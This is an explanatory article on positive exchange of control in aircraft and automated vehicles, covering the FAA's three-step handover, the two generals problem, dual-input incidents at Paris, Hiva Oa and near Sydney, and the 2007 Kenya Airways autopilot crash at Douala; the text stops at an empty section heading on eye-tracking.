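# Positive exchange of control in robot and vehicle takeovers

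## How pilots hand over the controls, and what the exchange is for

Positive exchange of control is a procedure for passing a machine from one operator to another, in which the transfer is complete only when the party who receives the message has explicitly acknowledged it. Its best-known form comes from flight training. A training aircraft usually has two sets of controls, so the student and the instructor can each fly it, and they use a fixed dialogue of three short sentences to establish who is flying. Operators also need to know who is in control on ships with several steering stations, locomotives that a worker drives by radio from the ground, drones that pass between ground stations, and cars that drive themselves part of the time.

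### The three steps

The standard American wording comes from *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), advisory circular AC 61-115 from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. An advisory circular like this one recommends a practice without making it law.

An instructor who wants the student to fly says "You have the flight controls." The student answers immediately, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends a visual check during the exchange to confirm that the other person has hold of the controls. Student and instructor should go over this procedure before the flight.

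To give the aircraft back, the student starts the same dialogue with the roles reversed. The FAA requires the student to stay on the controls and keep flying, even after saying "you have it," until the instructor says "I have the flight controls."

The instructor, unlike the student, may take the controls when necessary and calmly announce it without waiting for a reply. The FAA's reason is that anxious students "can be incredibly strong", and an instructor who has to wrestle one for the controls may not be able to recover the aircraft. Taking over by announcement alone is an exception for emergencies and does not meet the definition of positive exchange given above.

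The case for the three steps rests on accounts of what happened without them and on reasoning about what each step does. A 1995 FAA circular called the procedure "proven" and referred to accident statistics and "numerous accidents" in which pilots misunderstood who was flying, but it gave no figures. The FAA's later *Airplane Flying Handbook* made the visual check part of the procedure and called the procedure "highly recommended" instead of "proven", but it didn't say how many accidents there had been either. They would be hard to count. A pilot examiner writing for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) points out that many botched transfers do too little damage to be recorded in the accident database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

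### Who has control, and who thinks so

Control authority is the status of the person or system whose commands the machine obeys at a given moment. Each party also has a belief about who holds that authority, and the belief can be wrong. In a small training aircraft, speech changes only the pilots' beliefs, while the aircraft responds to whoever is pushing on the controls. An instructor may be in charge by agreement and still be unable to move the stick because the student has frozen on it.

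Either party can start a transfer. The one that holds control can offer it ("you have the controls"), or the one that wants control can claim it ("I have the controls"). The U.S. Air Force (2016) teaches both in its manual for the T-6, a trainer in which the pilots sit one behind the other. The pilot flying normally offers control, but the aircraft commander may claim it at any time, and the other pilot must then give it up at once.

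With two parties, A and B, there are four combinations of belief.

| A thinks | B thinks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I have it" | "A has it" | Agreement on A |
| "B has it" | "I have it" | Agreement on B |
| "I have it" | "I have it" | Dual input: both act on the controls |
| "B has it" | "A has it" | Unattended control: nobody acts |

The examiner who wrote for AOPA saw the last of these at a grass airstrip. Two flight instructors were in an Aeronca Champ, a light two-seater, when it touched down, swung left, turned completely around and scraped a wingtip along the grass. They explained afterwards that each had thought the other was landing.

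A second case is less clear. In October 2014 a Piper PA-28 hit a berm short of the runway during a flight review, a periodic check of a licensed pilot's skills. According to the NTSB report quoted in AOPA's *Emphasizing positive control*, both men saw that the aircraft was low. The instructor expected the other pilot to add power and did not touch the controls or speak. The other pilot did not react either. This looks like unattended control, but the quoted findings do not establish that the pilot thought the instructor was flying, and he may have frozen instead.

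Dual input can also continue after the pilots have agreed who is flying. On a test for new instructors, the same examiner took the controls of a Piper Archer in what seemed a clear exchange, then found the rudder pedals oddly stiff because the candidate's feet were still on them. The candidate withdrew when challenged, but gradually returned to the controls during the next manoeuvre. Airline crews have also had two pilots on the controls, and the Air Force manual warns of fatal accidents in which two pilots tried to fly at once.

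Pilots can also agree on who should fly before that person has taken the controls. One of the examiner's students, unnerved by gusts just before landing, threw up his hands, pulled his feet off the pedals and yelled "Your airplane!" It was clear that the examiner was supposed to fly, but for a moment nobody was flying. The landing went well only because the examiner's hands and feet were already close to the controls. This case, which the table leaves out, explains why the FAA wants pilots to check the other person's hands as well as get a reply.

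### What each message adds

In an offer, instructor A is flying and wants student B to take over. Here *p* stands for the fact that A is handing B the controls, and K<sub>B</sub> *p* means "B knows that *p*".

If B hears A's first sentence, K<sub>B</sub> *p* holds, but A does not yet know whether B heard. If the intercom cut out, B still believes that A is flying. If A let go of the controls while speaking, nobody is flying the aircraft, but if A is still holding them, A can keep flying and repeat the sentence when no answer comes.

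When B replies, "I have the flight controls", A knows that B heard and accepted (K<sub>A</sub> K<sub>B</sub> *p*). The reply is both an acknowledgement and a read-back, which repeats the message's content so that the sender can catch an error. If B said only "roger", A would have to guess what B had agreed to. Once A hears the reply, A can let go. If the reply never arrives, B is flying while A is still holding on. A can resolve this dual input by repeating the offer.

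A's second "You have the flight controls" produces K<sub>B</sub> K<sub>A</sub> K<sub>B</sub> *p*, meaning B knows that A got the reply. If this last message is lost, B is flying and A has let go, as both wanted, but B lacks confirmation. B cannot distinguish this from the previous failure, because in both cases B spoke and heard nothing back, but B can respond to both by continuing to fly and asking. A never finds out whether the third message arrived.

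When an instructor claims the controls, a missed message does not leave the aircraft without a pilot, provided the instructor takes hold before saying "I have the controls." If the student misses those words, both are flying. If the instructor misses the student's reply, the instructor is flying but can't be sure the student has let go. If the student misses the instructor's confirmation, the student has let go but can't be sure the instructor is flying. The FAA does not give this argument, but it fits the circular, which lets an instructor take the controls by announcement and forbids a student to give them back that way.

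Flying schools disagree about when control passes. The FAA lets a student handing back the aircraft let go at the second sentence. The Air Force uses two sentences and a physical signal. The pilot taking over says "I have the aircraft" and noticeably shakes the stick, and the other pilot must never let go before that shake. US Navy students learn a stricter three-step formula from their T-6A manual, which appears in Integrated Publishing's *Assuming Control of the Air Craft*. No exchange has taken place unless both pilots complete all three steps. In a forum thread titled *How we currently teach it in USAF Pilot Training*, one instructor, tired of students snatching their hands away at the first word, treats the first sentence as an invitation to come onto the controls and ride along, the second as a statement of readiness, and the third as the order that transfers responsibility.

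Taken literally, the Navy's formula moves the weak point to the third and last sentence. An instructor who has said it considers the exchange complete, but a student who missed it should conclude that no exchange took place, and might let go. A separate instruction in the manual to keep flying until told otherwise prevents this.

Besides missing a message, pilots can mishear one or perceive one that nobody sent. "I've got it" could mean the controls or another aircraft the speaker has just spotted. The Air Force therefore requires the word "aircraft" and rules out "it" and "jet". The Navy's manual for the older T-34C trainer, reproduced by Integrated Publishing, requires "controls" and rules out "aircraft". Either word works if everyone in the cockpit uses the same one, though a pilot who moves between the services has to unlearn the old one. Integrated Publishing's *Change of Control of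 Aircraft* also includes a briefing in which Navy pilots agree that a bumped stick never counts as a transfer.

### Why a fourth message would not settle it

A never learns whether the third message arrived, and computer scientists have known since the 1970s that adding a fourth would not help. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978 as a story about two generals, now usually called the coordinated attack problem.

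*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a version of the story in which two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", but cannot count on B until an acknowledgement comes back. B sends one, but knows that A will stay put unless it arrives, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on.

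To prove this, suppose some protocol works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which the generals ever attack. It cannot be zero, because then B would know nothing of the plan. So there is a last message, and its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The protocol guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must attack even if that message is lost. But then one fewer message would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. So under any protocol that meets the generals' conditions, they never attack, even when every messenger gets through.

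Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to what they call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one level. The three cockpit sentences reach K<sub>B</sub> K<sub>A</sub> K<sub>B</sub> *p*, and even a hundred sentences would fall short of common knowledge.

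The problem remains even when delivery is reliable. Suppose every message is sure to arrive, either at once or after ε seconds, and nobody can tell which. Halpern and Moses show that each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" then takes another ε seconds to reach, so the parties never complete the series.

Coordination becomes somewhat easier if the parties may toss coins and accept a small risk of disagreeing, as in the protocols studied in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026). In the best known scheme, due to George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, one party secretly draws a random number *k* between 1 and *R*, the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in what it sends. Each party counts the levels of knowledge about the other it has reached, and acts only if it has received *k* and its count is at least *k*. The two counts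 never differ by more than one, so the parties disagree only when the counts differ and *k* equals the higher one, which has a probability of at most 1/*R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can guarantee a lower risk, improving on the earlier bound of 1/(*R* + 1). Three rounds would leave a risk of one in three, and reducing it to 1% would take a hundred rounds. These figures assume an opponent who picks the worst possible messages to destroy, so they are not estimates of how often a working intercom fails.

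Pilots manage because their problem is easier than the generals'. Either general loses by attacking alone, whereas in a cockpit some mistakes are more serious than others. Having both pilots hold the stick for a second or two at a safe height is usually a nuisance, but having nobody hold it for that long just above a runway can wreck the aircraft. A procedure can therefore work without certainty if it always errs towards the less serious mistake. Halpern and Moses make the general point that only strictly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that many practical tasks need less.

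### Indicators, timeouts and defaults

If more messages cannot remove the doubt, designers have to add something else, such as a signal that both parties perceive together. Each perceives it and can tell that the other is in a position to perceive it, which in practice comes close to common knowledge. The FAA's visual check works roughly like this when the pilots sit side by side. In the T-6, the pilots can barely see each other, so they use a stick shake, which both can feel through the linked controls. The shake also has an advantage over speech because a pilot must be holding the stick to shake it.

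Navy crews can make the whole exchange by gesture when the intercom fails. Integrated Publishing's *ICS Failure* reproduces the T-34C drill. A front-seat pilot who wants relief pats the top of the helmet and points to the other pilot, who shakes the stick to take over. The front-seat pilot then raises both hands above the shoulders. These gestures serve as offer, acknowledgement and confirmation. The last two are also physical evidence that the other pilot is holding the stick and the front-seat pilot has let go.

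The exchange can also include a timeout, a limit after which an unanswered transfer lapses or a fallback begins, so that the parties agree on what silence means. Without one, a party waiting for a reply cannot tell a slow answer from a lost one. Halpern and Moses show that if the parties share a clock and messages have a guaranteed maximum delay, a time-stamped message becomes common knowledge once that delay has passed. This guarantee disappears if the link can drop messages. For example, B may send an acceptance just before the deadline, and A, who never receives it, cancels. A timeout then limits how long the parties wait in doubt, but they may still end up with different beliefs.

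A safe default determines what should happen while they disagree. A train or a car can often brake to a stop, and the remote-control equipment on some locomotives combines this default with an acknowledgement that the operator has to give by hand. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its default has to be that someone keeps flying. The instruction to stay on the controls until the other pilot has claimed them provides that default. The right default depends on the situation as well as the machine, since stopping works well in a rail yard but poorly in the fast lane of a motorway.

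### When one of the parties is a machine

In a car with driving automation, one side of the exchange is software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the human supervises throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, but the user must be ready to take over on request, perhaps with only a few seconds to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*. Level 4 and 5 systems never require the user to take over, and Level 5 systems are not limited to set conditions. The 2021 revision also added remote assistance, in which a distant human advises a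 vehicle that keeps driving itself, and remote driving, in which the distant human steers, accelerates and brakes.

Researchers use conflicting terms for transfers of control between human and car. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found that some used "takeover" and "handover" for the same thing and others for opposite things. They propose that every transition involves both in parallel, with one agent taking over while the other hands over. They call the agent that requests the transition the initiator and the agent that gets the request the receiver. The receiver does not always end up with control. For example, when a driver claims the wheel from the automation, the driver is the initiator and the automation is the receiver.

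In these terms, a takeover request from a Level 3 car is an offer, with the automation as initiator and the driver as receiver. The car's designers have to decide how long the automation should keep driving if the driver doesn't respond, and what it should do after that.

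## Two airline pilots on the controls at once

An airline crew divides the work between a pilot flying, who handles the controls, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, works the radio and reads the checklists. The captain and the first officer (co-pilot) can each take either role. Except in a few abnormal situations, such as a control jam, only the pilot flying should move the main flight controls, and a pilot who wants to take them over has to announce it.

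Both pilots sometimes make control inputs at the same time. In 2006 Airbus sorted these dual inputs into three types, which the French air accident investigator BEA summarises in *Dual inputs*. Spurious inputs are small and brief, and usually come from knocking the stick by accident. Comfort inputs are short corrections by a monitoring pilot who wants to improve the flight path. They do little harm unless the aircraft's movement surprises the pilot flying, who then tries to counter it. Instinctive inputs are larger, longer reactions to something unexpected.

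Airbus was writing about aircraft in which each pilot has a sidestick. The sticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. BEA argues that dual inputs also happen on aircraft with conventional, linked controls, although people in aviation long thought of them as a sidestick problem. It describes three events in which a captain who was monitoring reacted instinctively to what looked like imminent danger.

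### How linked columns come apart

With conventional controls, each pilot has a column that moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. A link makes the two columns move together. If ice or a loose object jammed one side, the link would hold the other side too, so designers add a mechanism that separates them when a pilot pushes or pulls hard enough. BEA describes an Air Tahiti turboprop flight on which the captain's side would not move fully nose-down. The co-pilot's push separated the two sides as intended, and the co-pilot landed without difficulty.

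Two pilots pulling against each other load this mechanism in the same way as a jam. On the Boeing 777, the columns desynchronise when the opposing forces differ by more than 23 kg (about 50 lb). The elevators then follow the average of the two column positions. If one pilot pulls and the other pushes equally far, the average is neutral and the aircraft barely responds to either pilot. The columns resynchronise automatically once the opposing forces drop below the threshold.

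The ATR 72, a twin-engine turboprop, has a separate elevator for each pilot's control column, and a mechanism at the tail connects the two elevators. They disconnect when the pilots apply opposing forces of 50 to 55 decanewtons (daN) each, roughly the weight of 50 to 55 kg. Each column then moves only the elevator on its own side, and the crew cannot reconnect them in flight. Continued opposite inputs make the flight path hard to control, and at high speed they can overload the tail.

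### Paris, 5 April 2022

An Air France 777 carrying 177 passengers from New York was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in cloud, with the first officer flying by hand. According to FlightGlobal's summary of BEA's final report, he became concerned that the aircraft was banking to the left, although it was responding normally to his inputs. He called for a go-around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away.

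The captain had put a hand on the control to feel what the first officer was doing. When the first officer pulled harder than usual and the nose rose quickly, the captain pushed the other way, probably by reflex. BEA could not determine whether the captain's hand had already been interfering with the first officer's inputs.

Both pilots made inputs for 53 seconds, and for 12 of those the pitch controls were desynchronised. The nose reached 24° above the horizon, where about 15° is typical for a go-around. Neither pilot knew that he was fighting the other, and the captain at first suspected a jam. In a radio recording described in The National's *Air France pilots pulled in opposite directions in Paris landing scare* (2022), a pilot in the background says "stop, stop" and the captain tells the tower that the jet was "all over the place". (BEA dates the event to 5 April in *Serious incident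 to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*; "5 May" in *Dual inputs* is a misprint.)

The captain began to act on the controls without first saying that he was taking control, so the first officer had nothing to acknowledge. The crew did talk, but in non-standard phrases, and a cry of "stop" does not make clear which pilot should let go. The captain eventually called out that he had taken control, and from then on he alone made inputs.

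BEA also had pilots reproduce the fight in a simulator. The forum thread *Dual Input* quotes the results from the final report. Some pilots found it hard to anticipate what the other was doing, while others recognised the desynchronisation immediately and asked for only one pilot on the controls. As soon as one pilot said "you have control" and let go, the controls felt normal again.

The columns synchronise because a pilot physically lets go, so this test does not show what the words add. But it does show that either pilot in Paris could have ended the fight by offering control, without persuading the other to give it up. The risk is that both pilots offer control and let go at the same moment.

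### Hiva Oa, 4 April 2022

A day earlier, a co-pilot was flying an Air Tahiti ATR 72 with 53 passengers through turbulence on approach to the island of Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. BEA's *Serious incident to the ATR72-212A registered F-ORVS on Monday 4 April 2022* (2025) reconstructs the landing second by second. About 90 feet above the airfield, the wind changed abruptly. The aircraft lost 21 knots of airspeed in five seconds, and the captain called for power.

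As the co-pilot began to raise the nose for landing, the captain pulled his column to its limit in less than half a second, without announcing it. The co-pilot pushed his, probably because he thought his own input had been wrong. The elevators separated when the captain was pulling with 65 daN of force and the co-pilot was pushing with 30. Less than a second later, the wheels hit the runway at almost 3 g.

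The aircraft bounced. The captain called a go-around and about a second later said that he had the controls. Both pilots kept making opposite inputs until the co-pilot asked whether the captain had the controls and the captain confirmed it. The conflict had lasted 11 seconds from the landing, about nine of them after the captain first said he had the controls.

In this case, the captain claimed control late and the co-pilot did not acknowledge it. The claim coincided with the alarm for the separated elevators, and BEA does not establish whether the co-pilot heard the captain. The co-pilot told investigators he had not known that he and the captain were working against each other. Although the captain had received no reply, he repeated the claim only when the co-pilot asked.

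### Near Sydney, 20 February 2014

The third event did the most damage. A Virgin Australia Regional Airlines ATR 72 was descending towards Sydney, with the first officer flying, when a tailwind suddenly weakened and the airspeed rose towards the 250-knot limit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported on it in *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage* (2019).

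The first officer had already raised the nose twice to slow down. The captain urged him to "grab it", then took hold of the other column and disconnected the autopilot. He pulled back, telling the first officer to "pull it up". The first officer was pulling too, and together they subjected the aircraft to 3.3 g, above its limit of 2.5 g. As the nose came up, the first officer eased off and then pushed. The two elevators disconnected from each other about a second after the captain had started to pull, and the uneven load damaged the tail. A cabin crew member broke a leg. Engineers missed the damage in the inspection afterwards, and the aircraft made 13 more flights before anyone found it.

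The airline's takeover procedure had two steps, "I have control" and "You have control". The captain made his call five to six seconds after taking hold of the controls, about three seconds after the elevators had separated. The first officer responded and let go, so the exchange worked once the captain started it, but the tail was already damaged. "Pull it up" had not helped because it is an instruction for someone who is still flying.

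The ATSB points out that the airline's procedure makes some overlap likely. It required the pilot flying to keep control until the other pilot said he had taken it. Under this default, which flying schools also use, both pilots briefly hold the controls during a transfer. This is usually harmless in steady flight, but if the monitoring pilot steps in during a manoeuvre because there is no time to discuss it, both are likely to be making inputs.

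The linked control columns did not warn either pilot of what the other was doing. The ATR's link is at the tail, and the long control runs between the cockpit and the elevators stretch under load, so the first officer could let his column return to neutral while the captain held the other about 6° back. With a rigid link, the first officer would have had to push to move his column, and would have noticed that something was wrong. Both pilots were probably watching the airspeed display instead of each other's hands, and they had no spoken warning either.

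### What Airbus uses instead

Airbus sidesticks are not mechanically linked to each other. The flight control system adds the two pilots' inputs together, up to the maximum that one stick could command, so two pilots who both pull can get a stronger response than either intended. After several incidents, Airbus accepted that procedures might not be enough and added visual and audible warnings that both sticks are in use. Each stick also has a priority button that temporarily disables the other stick.

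The warning alerts both pilots to the overlap, but they still have to agree who lets go. The button gives one pilot control even if the other hasn't heard the claim or has frozen on the stick. On the ATR and the 777, a captain who says "I have control" still depends on the other pilot to release the column.

Dassault's Falcon 7X business jet has a similar button. Aerossurance's *Falcon 7X LOC-I Due To Solder Defect* describes an incident, started by a technical defect, in which a first officer used the button to override the commander's inputs and asked him to stop. The load on the aircraft then fell from a peak of 4.6 g to less than 1.5 g, and the crew regained control after about two and a half minutes. This single case doesn't show how often the button helps.

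Pilots with sidesticks can also react before they speak. ATSB cites a 2012 approach to Lyon in which an instructor on an Airbus A320 responded to a ground-proximity alert by pulling up without saying that he was taking over. He and the pilot he was training then made opposite inputs before he took control.

A dual-input warning would probably have come too late to save the ATR's tail near Sydney. The crew would have had about one second to notice it, understand it and let go, and the ATSB says people normally take seconds to react to an unexpected warning. A warning could have made more difference in Paris, where the pilots worked against each other on the controls for most of a minute, or at Hiva Oa after the bounce.

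### How often it happens

After the Paris incident, Air France started monitoring its 777s and 787s for dual inputs and searched five years of flight data for simultaneous forces on the pitch controls that lasted more than a second in manual flight. It found no other desynchronisation, but it did find dual inputs, typically when the pilot flying raised the nose for take-off or landing and the monitoring pilot briefly joined in.

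In 2022 the rate was 0.4 per 1,000 flights on the 777s and 0.44 on the airline's Airbus fleet. But pilots reported a much smaller share of the events on the 777. According to BEA, this is because the Airbus warning prompts crews to file a report.

These figures support BEA's view that dual inputs are not limited to sidesticks, and that pilots' reports are a poor way to count them on aircraft without a warning. This may be why ATSB found only Airbus cases when it searched for earlier investigations that had identified dual inputs.

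The warning may still help even though the rates are similar. It comes on only after a dual input has begun, so its main benefit should be to shorten the overlap, and BEA does not compare how long overlaps lasted. BEA also describes the Airbus figure as a rate of "reported occurrences" without saying whether Air France applied the same one-second threshold to both fleets.

The rates are even less informative about callouts. They do not separate takeovers that the monitoring pilot announced from those made silently. They are also calculated per flight, but measuring the callout's reliability requires the number of takeovers and how often the other pilot released the controls in time. Airlines have little reason to record takeovers that go smoothly.

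ATR gave the ATSB another count, which found 30 dual inputs in 53,271 flights, or 0.56 per 1,000. In 25 of them, the pilots were working in opposite directions. Five in six happened on final approach, when a monitoring pilot has little time to speak before acting. The event near Sydney was the only one above 200 knots, which helps explain why it was so destructive. The difference between the airline's rate of 0.4 and ATR's 0.56 means little, because they counted events on different aircraft and in different ways.

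### Whether clearer procedures are enough

BEA calls the principle of announcing a takeover "fragile" in dynamic and stressful situations, and its Air Tahiti report says the principle had proved "ineffective" in very dynamic ones. In all three events, the captain moved the controls before announcing the takeover. BEA's 2025 safety leaflet on the Air Tahiti event notes that captains tend to act by reflex even when they are monitoring.

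However, BEA chose these events because the two pilots' controls had disconnected from each other. In many other emergencies, a captain may have said "I have control" and the other pilot let go at once. The three cases show that the callout can fail when a pilot is startled or hurried, but not how often.

The manufacturers and airlines have mostly responded with clearer procedures and more training. Boeing now advises pilots always to have a "clear understanding" of who has control, and recommends that airlines standardise how control is transferred. Air France has given crews access to Boeing's description of the desynchronisation mechanism, and trains them on the risk of dual inputs in all its aircraft, with or without a dual-input warning.

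ATR maintained that standard operating procedures were sufficient to prevent dual inputs. ATSB replied that ATR's own data showed they still occurred. In *ATR Flight Controls* (2017), EASA, the European regulator, had also treated dual inputs as a matter of crew resource management, which is training in how crews communicate and share work. ATSB (2019) asked EASA and ATR for aircraft that better tolerate inadvertent dual inputs. In November 2024 ATSB closed the issue of the ATR's weak feedback and missing warning as "not addressed". It reasoned that crew resource management may make dual inputs less likely but has not been shown to prevent them. ATSB also wants the aircraft's structure to withstand foreseeable crew mistakes, as it does foreseeable equipment failures. It closed *Consideration of transient elevator deflections from a pitch disconnect* as only partially addressed.

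The ATSB is right that a procedure cannot rule out dual inputs if crews sometimes break it. But the two 2022 events are a weak test of what training could do, because neither crew had been trained on this problem. The European bulletin was five years old when the ATR landed at Hiva Oa, yet Air Tahiti's manuals and courses did not mention opposite dual inputs. The documents available to Air France's 777 pilots also did not explain what simultaneous inputs would do.

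Air Tahiti has since added the theory to its courses, and ATR has added dual inputs to its training for new ATR pilots, captains and instructors. ATR does not want pilots to practise opposing each other on the controls until the elevators separate, because it considers this counterproductive.

Training is more likely to shorten a dual input than to prevent it from starting. A captain who pulls on the controls by reflex may not have time to speak first, but either pilot can learn to suspect that the other is also making inputs when the controls feel wrong, and to ask who is flying. Some of the pilots in BEA's simulator tests did this immediately, while the co-pilot at Hiva Oa took 11 seconds.

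After Hiva Oa, BEA made two formal recommendations, both about weather information. It did not call for a dual-input warning on aircraft with linked controls, but it wants airlines to monitor dual inputs equally closely on every type of aircraft. If airlines also recorded how long each dual input lasted and when the pilots spoke, they could check whether the new training makes dual inputs shorter.

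## Handing the aircraft to the autopilot

A pilot who hands the aircraft to the autopilot gets no spoken reply. On a Boeing 737, the pilot presses a button marked CMD, for "command", on the mode control panel. The flight mode annunciator, a separate strip at the top of the main flight display, shows whether the autopilot has engaged and which automatic modes are active. The FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, written by an advisory committee on airline training, describes the annunciator as the place where pilots find out "who is doing what".

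An autopilot has many modes, and each leaves the pilots different work. For example, one mode turns the aircraft onto a heading they selected, while another only holds the bank angle they set by hand. Pilots therefore need mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active and what they still have to do themselves.

### Douala, 5 May 2007

Kenya Airways flight 507, a Boeing 737-800, took off from Douala in Cameroon just after midnight, with thunderstorms nearby. It crashed into a mangrove swamp less than two minutes later, killing all 114 people on board. According to the notice that Cameroon's civil aviation authority published with its official report, *Technical Investigation* (CCAA, 2010), a slow roll to the right began at about 1,000 feet. *Beyond Redemption* (Lacagnina, 2010) retells the report's reconstruction of the flight.

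The aircraft tended to roll slightly to the right, and the captain, who was flying, at first corrected this with the control wheel. At about 1,000 feet the crew selected a heading further right to avoid the storms, and the pilots stopped making inputs to the flight controls. At 1,600 feet the captain said "OK, command", the callout for engaging the autopilot. Flight data show that one pilot pressed the button, but the autopilot did not engage, probably because someone was pushing forward on a control column at the same moment. The first officer said nothing, and neither pilot noticed that the annunciator showed that the autopilot was not engaged.

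| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:06:00 | Lift-off |
| about 00:06:24 | The captain stops moving the controls |
| 00:06:42 | "OK, command", with the aircraft banked 11° right |
| 00:07:19 | "Bank angle" warning, at about 34° |
| 00:07:23 | The autopilot engages in a limited mode, at 50° |
| 00:07:31 | The bank reaches 90° and a spiral dive begins |
| 00:07:42 | Impact |

Lacagnina gives the last four times, and the others follow from two more summaries of the official report. FlightGlobal reports that the captain made the call 42 seconds after lift-off and that the flight lasted 1 minute 42 seconds. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-8AL 5Y-KYA, Saturday 5 May 2007*, the captain released the controls for 55 seconds and took hold of them again just before the warning.

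Nobody was flying the aircraft for nearly a minute. The captain had let go of the controls about 18 seconds before he called for the autopilot, so its failure to engage accounts for only the last 37 seconds or so. Flying schools teach pilots to stay on the controls until the other pilot has taken over, but the captain did not stay on them until the autopilot had. His early release is also hard to reconcile with the report's explanation that pressure on a control column kept the autopilot from engaging, since such pressure means that one of the pilots was still touching the column.

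The roll was slow and at first turned the aircraft in the direction the crew wanted. When the aircraft turned past the selected heading of 139°, the flight director bars, which show a pilot where to steer, moved left. The crew changed the selected heading to 120°. The first officer then asked "I continue with heading?" and got no answer, and the selected heading changed again, to 165°. Because no autopilot was following these settings, the changes only moved the bars. Both pilots also reset their altimeters, using the same display that showed the growing bank.

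According to the report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the captain behaved "as though the autopilot [was] effectively engaged". Automatic trim adjustments may have strengthened that impression. *B738, vicinity Douala Cameroon, 2007* is more cautious, reporting that investigators could not determine whether the pilots knew the autopilot was off. The first officer may have thought that the autopilot or the captain was flying. If the captain did believe the autopilot was engaged, this was as close to unattended control as a person and a machine can come. The autopilot has no belief about who is flying, but the captain would have been relying on it while it was doing nothing.

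The aircraft was still recoverable after the 55 seconds. A Boeing simulation showed that a pilot who was not disoriented could easily have levelled the wings when the warning sounded. The captain, surprised by the alarm, turned the wheel right, left, right and left again. He then pressed the CMD button a second time and the autopilot did engage, but in a mode called control wheel steering, which did not follow the selected heading and only acted to reduce the bank to 30°. The captain apparently did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and he again moved the controls and pushed the right rudder pedal. In the last seconds the two pilots made opposite inputs, as the crews in Paris and Hiva Oa later did.

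The crew had trouble with both attempts to engage the autopilot. After the first, they needed to know that it was off. After the second, a correct report that it was on would not have been enough, because the captain also needed to know which mode it was in.

### Whether the crew had a rule to follow

Kenya Airways disputes the official finding that its crews did not have to confirm autopilot engagement or announce changes on the annunciator. In a statement reproduced in Capital FM's *Kenya Airways faults 2007 crash report* (2010), the airline says its procedures required both. Lacagnina's account is closer to the airline's. He writes that under company procedures the pilot flying engages the autopilot and announces it, and the other pilot cross-checks.

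If the airline is right, the two pilots at Douala skipped a confirmation they were supposed to make. The case is then better evidence of how easily crews drop such a check than of what happens at an airline that doesn't require one.

The commission also tried to explain the first officer's silence. It described him, a 23-year-old with 170 hours on the 737, as reserved and subdued by a domineering captain of 52. A Kenya Airways captain rejected this description and pointed out that the report elsewhere called the flight's captain very friendly. The first officer had also corrected the captain just before take-off, when the captain told the controller "left" instead of "right". He could evidently speak up about a slip he had noticed, so he may have stayed silent about the autopilot because he had not looked.

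### Reading a display and getting a reply

A pilot looking at the weather radar can still hear a co-pilot say "I have control", but the annunciator helps only if the pilot reads it. An autopilot's failure to engage is also easier to overlook than a co-pilot's failure to reply. The pilot may notice the co-pilot's silence, but when the autopilot fails to engage, the annunciator keeps showing what it showed before.

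Handing control to an autopilot is in one respect easier than handing it to a person, because the autopilot needs no confirmation that the pilot knows it is engaged. One correct reading of the annunciator is enough for the pilot who makes it. Two pilots, however, may each be unsure what the other heard, which leads to the endless acknowledgements of the two generals problem. That problem remains between them when the autopilot is flying, since each needs to know the autopilot's state and that the other knows it too.

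Mode callouts are meant to solve that problem. One pilot reads out a change on the annunciator so that both are aware of it. But a callout can be wrong, because a pilot may press the button and say "command" without looking at the annunciator. That pilot is reporting only what they asked the autopilot to do, and the other pilot can't tell from the word whether they checked. The captain's "OK, command" at Douala was a callout of this kind.

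The cockpit's layout makes this mistake easier to make. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research into confusion about automation, Mumaw (2000) listed as a concern the separation between the mode control panel, where pilots make their selections, and the annunciator, where they see the result. He added that some modes change without pilot action, so even a pilot who remembers every button press can be wrong about the current mode. The British regulator, quoted by the FAA committee, advises pilots to check the annunciator after every change they select on the panel.

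### How airlines use callouts

Airbus and Boeing both recommend announcing mode changes, but let each airline write its own procedure. The FAA committee sorted the procedures into four kinds. Pilots may say every change aloud, point to it, check it silently on their own, or use a mixture of these.

In test trials, crews were more aware of the modes when they called out every change. But airlines told an FAA working group that the callouts were a burden and that busy crews missed them. Researchers and observers who rode along on flights also reported that pilots often missed or deliberately skipped callouts when workload was high, particularly near airports. The committee gives no rate for these omissions. They are a problem for the rule whatever their rate, because a busy crew is also more likely to lose track of the automation.

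Some airlines went further and tried to have both pilots speak at every mode change, which is close to positive exchange of control. They had the same difficulties, and either went back to their earlier procedure or reduced the requirement. A student and an instructor may exchange controls a few times in a lesson, but an autopilot can change modes many times in one flight, often exactly as the crew expected. If pilots have to say the same words for every change, the words are likely to become routine.

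The committee says callouts work if pilots make them "cognitively as opposed to rote", but it is more concerned with whether pilots understand what a mode will do and which mode will follow. At Douala, that understanding would have mattered most after the second button press, when the autopilot was on but not following the selected heading.

### What eye-tracking adds

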